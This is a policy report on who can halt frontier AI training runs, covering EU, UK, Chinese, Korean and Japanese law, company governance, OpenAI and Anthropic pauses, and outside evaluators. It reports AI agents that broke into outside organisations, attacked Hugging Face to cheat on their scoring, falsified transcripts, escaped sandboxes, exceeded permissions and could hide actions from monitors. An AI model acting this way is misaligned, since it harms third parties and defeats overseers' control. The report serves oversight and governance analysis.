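| Gives it to staff in Dublin as a coding agent | Yes on Pistillo's reading, doubtful under the guidelines | The same |
| Loses control of its agents, which break into a European company | Yes, according to the Commission official | The same |
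| Sells a smaller model in the EU, trained on its answers | Yes, for the smaller model | Use all its powers over the smaller model, and perhaps ask about the larger one |
| Changes its mind and prepares to sell the original in the EU | Yes, with duties from the start of pretraining | Use all its powers, including keeping the model off the market |

Even where the Act applies, a developer can't withdraw a model from the market if it never sold that model. The Commission would have to request that the developer reduce the risk, and then resort to a fine. A fine would put real pressure on a developer with many European customers, but a developer with no business in Europe could probably ignore it.

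### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and use its formal powers if the talks fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But it sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

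Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had replied to the requests about their safety and security measures. Mondaq's account of the requests differs and is more specific. If it is right, far fewer developers may have had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not named the developers.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office was looking into the summer's breaches. The office had asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

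It isn't clear whether these were new requests. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, mentioned questions about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models, which closely match the August set. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached both companies in October and asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

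In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg they expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies to their requests. The sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts accepted this, the research exemption would protect much less of a commercial developer's work than its wording suggests.

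OpenAI would have another defence. Its agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, three weeks before the European Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission had promised that in the first year it would treat companies that signed the Code as acting in good faith, even if they did not fully implement every commitment immediately. OpenAI signed the Code and could argue that the promise covers the breach, though officials probably had delays in paperwork in mind rather than a break-in at another company.

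The case also provides little evidence of how fast the Commission could act against a run in progress, because OpenAI had shut down the tests before the powers took effect. Politics may also slow the Commission down. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase the tension.

**Data protection.** Europe's privacy regulators have so far had more direct influence on training than the AI Office. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, but went ahead in 2025. In August 2024, the same regulator asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order against X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend the practice. These regulators can ban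 a company from using personal data unlawfully, whether or not the resulting model is dangerous. A developer can usually comply by removing the disputed data and continuing the run.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government has a capable team for testing frontier models but little power to act on its findings. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines models by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory right to see a model and cannot block a release. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

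Some older UK laws could apply in some cases. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the purchase of a sensitive company or technology. They might use it to stop a developer from selling a model's weights, but not from training the model. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, much as EU regulators can.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK. The emergency must have happened or be about to happen, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They might be able to use it if AI agents were spreading through hospital computers, but an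 alarming test result would probably not be enough.

Location also limits what the UK can do. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law applies to many of the people who design Google's models. But Google could still train those models in another country.

### China

China regulates public AI services closely but leaves research largely alone. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer them to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a model and use it internally without the assessment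 or filing.

The assessments also focus on different dangers than the American and European safety frameworks do. The technical standard behind them lists 31 risks, most of which concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or violations of individual rights. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published guidance that discusses loss of control over AI, but companies don't have to follow it.

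The Chinese government can also control a company without using these rules. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. An instruction to stop a training run would be a similar intervention, and a Chinese developer would find it very hard to refuse.

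This informal control isn't a legal power to halt a training run. Officials have published no criterion for using it that way, and a developer would have little prospect of challenging them in court. Outsiders might never learn that officials had used it. The Chinese government also wants the country's developers to catch up with their American rivals, so it has a reason not to stop them over a risk that is still uncertain.

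### South Korea and Japan

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the science minister can investigate a company that may have neglected its safety duties and order it to stop or correct any violation. A developer that had skipped its risk assessment could normally comply by carrying one out. The minister would have little basis for ordering a developer to stop training if it had already assessed and reduced the risks as the law requires.

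The maximum fine for disobeying such an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Anthropic spends that much on computing in less than a minute. The law took effect in January 2026, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A Korean company might obey anyway to stay on good terms with the ministry, but the fine alone would not deter a large foreign developer.

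Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 gives officials no way to force an unwilling developer to stop a training run, and it has no fines for developers. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice, and companies have a general duty to cooperate with its policies. This approach may still work well with Japanese firms that deal with the same ministries for years.

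### The US–China incident channel

A dangerous run in one country can affect people in another, as the Hugging Face breach showed. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the two governments would also hold regular talks, with the next due by November. The United States calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

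The channel could be useful if an American developer's agents broke into Chinese systems, or the reverse. A quick explanation might keep the other government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. Officials could also use the channel to ask for a training run to stop.

But a communication channel between the United States and China does not authorise either government to inspect the other's data centres, demand records from its developers or order them to halt. Each would have to act through its own laws and influence over companies. If China warned the United States about a dangerous run at an American company, US officials would have no more power to stop it than they have now.

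## Who inside a company can stop a run, and when have they done so?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives decide whether to stop a training run. Boards and trustees oversee them, but their clearest power is to halt a model's release, and a committee at OpenAI holds it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed training in 2026. Each company decided for itself what to stop, what condition it had to meet before restarting and whether it had met that condition.

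### Executives, boards and trustees

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the company that trains the models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose this structure, on several conditions. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings set them out in a statement of no objection and California's Rob Bonta in a memorandum of understanding:

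- The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair cannot sit on the corporation's board.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

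The committee also reviews safety practices during development, so it could argue that a pause in training is a safeguard it may require. But the strongest step mentioned in the conditions is halting a release, and the committee is not known to have used that power. Its members also depend on the company for information, and in July even the leaders handling the first security incident did not know about the agents' message board.

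Day-to-day authority lies lower in the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It adds that these judgments "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which does not commit OpenAI to taking every decision to either body.

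Staff and software can stop a single job without waiting for an executive. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. Each research job has an ID number, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. Once a monitoring system cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software blocks output for all research jobs. However, a run that raises no alert will continue unless someone at the company decides to stop it.

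On 16 November, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation over the Hugging Face breach, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The reported claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rather than on the 2025 memorandum. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

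The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the count is right, outsiders judging whether OpenAI should have paused earlier knew of at most a third of the incidents.

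**Anthropic** is also a public benefit corporation. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. They can't order a run to stop, but they could choose directors who would stop it or replace the chief executive. The run might well finish before that happened. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the 2025 versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough.

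Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation. It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Internal bodies review DeepMind's plans for a model that approaches a dangerous level of ability.

### What the frameworks promise

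OpenAI has made the clearest promise to stop. It has committed to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level and which safeguards are adequate, so it controls when the halt starts and ends.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version better organised than the original but a weak commitment, because OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

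Google DeepMind has mostly promised to review its models. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case before release, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It did not clearly promise to stop training while it prepared the safety case.

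Anthropic's original promise was closer to OpenAI's. In 2023 it promised to pause training if a model's abilities were outpacing its safeguards. The revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced that general pledge with a promise to delay development only if Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. It can resume once it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or once it no longer has that lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom hold such a lead for long.

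A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the promise is now weakest when companies are competing most closely, which is also when a company has most reason to cut corners.

Anthropic had changed a promise before. In September 2023 it committed to define its fourth AI Safety Level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully defined the fourth level. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was out of date and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also pointed out that it had by then set capability thresholds for the fourth level. It had not published the detailed warning-sign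 tests it originally promised.

California's SB 53 makes large developers follow their published frameworks, but OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to comply with it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the laws of California and the EU, and noted that some practices in its main framework go beyond what the law requires. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, TheZvi, that Anthropic also wrote a compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that broke a promise to halt could argue that the promise was never part of the framework it adopted under the law.

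### The pauses at OpenAI

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each type of job before letting it resume (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also stopped internal use of the research model behind most of the attack.

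OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company tested its safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

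The pause has ended, but OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored.

The next pause came on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error during training and reached the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company stopped training its most capable models and stopped testing them or using them internally with tools. In July, it had taken eight days to respond.

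The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, and training now runs without live internet access. After the tests, OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a fairly modest claim, because a capable model might find a harder route.

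The public learned about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the risks of AI systems, had reported flaws they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). After the run had restarted, METR agreed to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

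OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to a late September *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing the model as an example of one it had held back.

### The delays at Anthropic

In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

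Anthropic's longest delay moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January 2027. Amodei (2026) announced the change on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The delay of at least six weeks is meant to give staff time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

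Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also repaired over 18,000 security flaws that it discovered in its own systems, and its most sensitive models now train and run on separate computers with tightly restricted access. These changes make it more plausible that Anthropic is using the delay for its stated purpose. Smaller-scale research and development continues, according to Mynavi News, so the company can still make progress towards the next model.

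Anthropic also postponed some product launches to improve its detection of misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further and improve monitoring, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Researchers can study the new model during that time, and can use it for safety and security work if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

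Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a comparable halt. The table also leaves out delays that the US government ordered or requested. For instance, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after officials found it had abilities similar to those that led them to restrict Anthropic's models. In every case below, the company itself made the decision, and OpenAI has generally not named the people responsible.

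| Halt and decider | Trigger | Scope | Length | Outside check before restart | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research jobs, July | Hugging Face breach | Frontier models running code or using internet tools | Varied by job; some still paused on 18 August | None announced | Each job meets new security controls |
| OpenAI: research model, July | Hugging Face breach | All ordinary use of the model | No end date announced | None announced | None announced |
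| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, disclosed in August | Hugging Face breach | Latest models intended for release | Two weeks | None announced | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | The breach and Astra's cyber abilities | One planned run | Until 28 August | None announced | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI: internal work on Astra, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber ability | Only work below the new security standard | Varied by job | None announced | Each job meets the standard |
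| OpenAI: most capable models, September | A model reached the internet during training | Training, testing and internal use with tools | 11 days, until 1 October | None announced | Flaws repaired after OpenAI's own attack tests |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its permissions in tests | Public release | Still held back on 18 November | Not applicable so far | Model meets OpenAI's safety standards |
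| Anthropic: training environments, summer | Followed break-ins during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | None announced | None announced |
| Anthropic: internal deployment | Need for more testing and monitoring | Full internal use of one advanced model | No dates announced | None announced | Testing and monitoring complete |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run | Higher safety standard; no incident | Large-scale pretraining; smaller research continues | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | None announced | Anthropic judges its security and alignment work sufficient |
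| Anthropic: waiting period | Completion of a model that advances the frontier | Use in research on later models' capabilities | 14 days | None announced | The period ends |

### Did the framework bind OpenAI over Astra?

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level, so it is the first test of the promise to halt. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

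OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. Eleven days later, it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the thresholds, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

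OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. It had also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, which began two days later.

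OpenAI's promised halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so by its own reading it never had to stop all work on the model. For the 25 days before that, it treated a possible Critical rating as a reason to tighten security but not to stop all work.

OpenAI can defend this under the framework's wording because it had not confirmed the rating and was already building the safeguards, and a halt has little purpose once those are in place. But a model can become more dangerous while the company is still testing it. In February OpenAI had treated another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, so it had a precedent for acting before it was certain. Under a stricter reading of the promise, the halt would have started on 7 August.

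The framework still seems to have affected the release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and trained it to refuse more harmful requests. At launch, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. For other users, monitoring software can interrupt a suspicious task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the flagged action before continuing, while tasks run through OpenAI's API stop. It's hard to tell how much of this caution came from the framework rather than the Hugging Face breach a few weeks earlier.

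Whether the safeguards were strong enough is a matter of judgment. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would have about a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.915^8) of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further filters that should catch many of those that get past the refusals. OpenAI also ran tests designed to induce a model to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of them, and Astra never did.

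These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't say how low a score would have led it to withhold the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra met a standard set in advance or whether OpenAI judged the results acceptable after seeing them. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its safeguards and restrict access, but it did not force the company to stop development.

By late September OpenAI had accepted that it needed clearer rules for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. By November every research job in which agents used OpenAI's models needed an approved safety case, but OpenAI still approved the cases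 itself.

### Is self-restraint working?

Amodei argues that careful companies can improve the whole industry, because rivals will copy a responsible practice if it helps them recruit engineers. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes acts well to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has little choice.

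The best evidence for self-restraint is that the companies stopped valuable work without a regulator ordering them to. OpenAI reacted much faster in September than in July and gave up a planned release in October. Anthropic delayed a run although no incident had forced it to, and apparently did more than its weakened policy required.

However, most of the pauses followed an embarrassing failure, and all of OpenAI's came while it was under close public scrutiny. Pauses can also help a company respond to legal action. OpenAI cited its September pause in response to Florida's request for a court order, although it had resumed training three days after the state filed that request.

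Anthropic's six-week delay probably cost at most about $1.4 billion, or 9 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. That estimate uses the rate at which the company spent on computing for research, training and internal use in that half-year. The actual cost should be lower, because smaller research continues and the company can use spare chips to serve customers. The lost time may matter more than the money. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, though he puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

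The stock-market listing is ambiguous evidence. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. A sceptic could point out that the company had already raised its money. But the announcement could also have hurt its share price, so the pressure of being a public company did not prevent a short delay.

Longer halts would put more strain on Anthropic's finances. The computing costs it could not avoid average roughly $41 billion a year, based on its earlier estimate of $518 billion over a decade. The Common Dreams article argues that these commitments, together with quarterly forecasts to shareholders, create a strong incentive against any pause, even one recommended by the company's own safety researchers. It suggests that regulators should make Anthropic disclose whether its computing contracts would allow a safety pause without a penalty. This disclosure would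 be useful because selling spare capacity may cover a six-week delay more easily than a year-long one.

So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can stop quickly and will accept delays of weeks, but neither has stopped long enough to lose its place among the leading developers. OpenAI continued to sell GPT-6 Astra while it held back GPT-6.1, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models while it postponed the next one.

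Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects to recognise that point if it comes. In January, Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if it finds its own security and alignment work inadequate.

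## What can outside evaluators see, and can they say no?

Outside evaluators test many frontier models before release, and since October 2026 some have worked inside the companies that train them. None can order a developer to stop. Nearly all need the developer's permission to see anything, so a company can decide in advance how much they learn about a training run. The main exception is the European Commission, which can demand access to a model under the AI Act.

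### Who tests the models?

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, at the government's expense. It said in 2024 that its tests were not meant to designate any system as safe. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI's role rests on executive decisions. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, an opinion piece from October 2025, proposed that Congress authorise CAISI.

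CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic in June. But the commerce secretary decides whether to restrict a model, and no rule requires him to restrict one because of a test result.

The nonprofit METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. METR says its donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic spends that much in about two days on computing for training, research and internal use.

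METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the center's statement that it would need to test the final version and fine-tune the model itself before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators now get access earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to release them, and to the raw text of the models' reasoning.

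Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Developers also hire specialists for narrower tests. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed virology tests for Anthropic's Mythos Preview with two commercial firms, Deloitte and Signature Science, according to an unofficial summary page, *SecureBio*.

In every case below, a bad result obliges nobody to stop training a model or to withhold it.

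| Evaluator | Basis of access | When testing can begin | What the developer can hold back | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreement | Before release | Anything it has not agreed to share | UK government | The institute publishes selected results |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreement | Before release | Anything it has not agreed to share | US government | The government |
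| METR, at Anthropic | Voluntary agreement | During development | Systems its own risk assessors cannot use | METR's donors | METR, apart from limited redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Voluntary agreement | During training | Material it considers too sensitive or difficult to share | OpenAI supplies computing and tools | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Contracted specialists | Contract | Usually before release | Anything outside the contract | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |

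A developer can also withdraw access. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations after its models' break-ins and has since resumed them with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The suspension may have prevented more break-ins, but it also cut off outsiders' access when they had the most reason to test.

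Evaluators can still publish an unwelcome conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research and judged that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its model was used. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor.

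METR had seen more evidence than the public had, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the published version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic did not have to change its plans in response to the review. The timing of such reviews also limits their influence. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, the month after the model's release.

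### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate the breach of Hugging Face, 16 days after the attack ended. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, and they worked there for six days in all.

The return visits gave Wijk and colleagues much more evidence. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which are records of what each agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for agents that had used the main message board. Allowing for overlap, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They estimated that their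 records covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators concluded from these records that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could cheat. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. These all appeared to be small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out tampering they had missed.

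OpenAI's agreement with the investigators left several important questions out of scope:

- how the behaviour arose during training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- whether its planned fixes would be effective

Anyone deciding whether to stop a training run would need answers to most of these questions. The day before the agreement, METR set out what a full investigation should cover, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had caused the behaviour. It expected such an investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

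The investigators couldn't test the model behind most of the attack either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them its own researchers couldn't access it. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent described another agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no deliberate deception by their analysis agents, but weren't confident they would have detected it.

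OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators were free to say whether the redactions mattered. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They reported that, apart from the cases they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

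A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after an air crash. The NTSB investigates by law and publishes its own conclusions, but it can only recommend changes. The Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to ground an aircraft. An AI investigator with the same rights as the NTSB would learn much more than METR did, but would still need a regulator to act on the findings.

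### The UK tests of Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 the UK institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company's network. The model failed most of its attempts, and the simulated network had no active defenders. Anthropic had already limited access to selected partners when it announced the model, so the published result did not cause that restriction.

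The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked to in more than a quarter of the simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

In OpenAI's own tests, Sol often tried to attack the surrounding systems and Astra never did. Someone who saw only those results would have concluded that Astra was much less likely than Sol to exceed its task, but the institute's results suggest the opposite. Both sets of results may be right, because they come from different tests. The public version, with its filters on, would probably attack much less often than the version the institute tested.

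The results became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI restricted use of the model's most advanced cyber abilities from the start, and no government is known to have ordered further restrictions because of the tests. OpenAI presumably learned of at least some results earlier, but outsiders can't tell whether those results influenced its decision to release the model.

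### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working from an agreed list of questions can miss a problem that nobody thought to include. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, can follow up on whatever looks wrong. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

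METR and Redwood had already tried a limited version at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

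On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's design. METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

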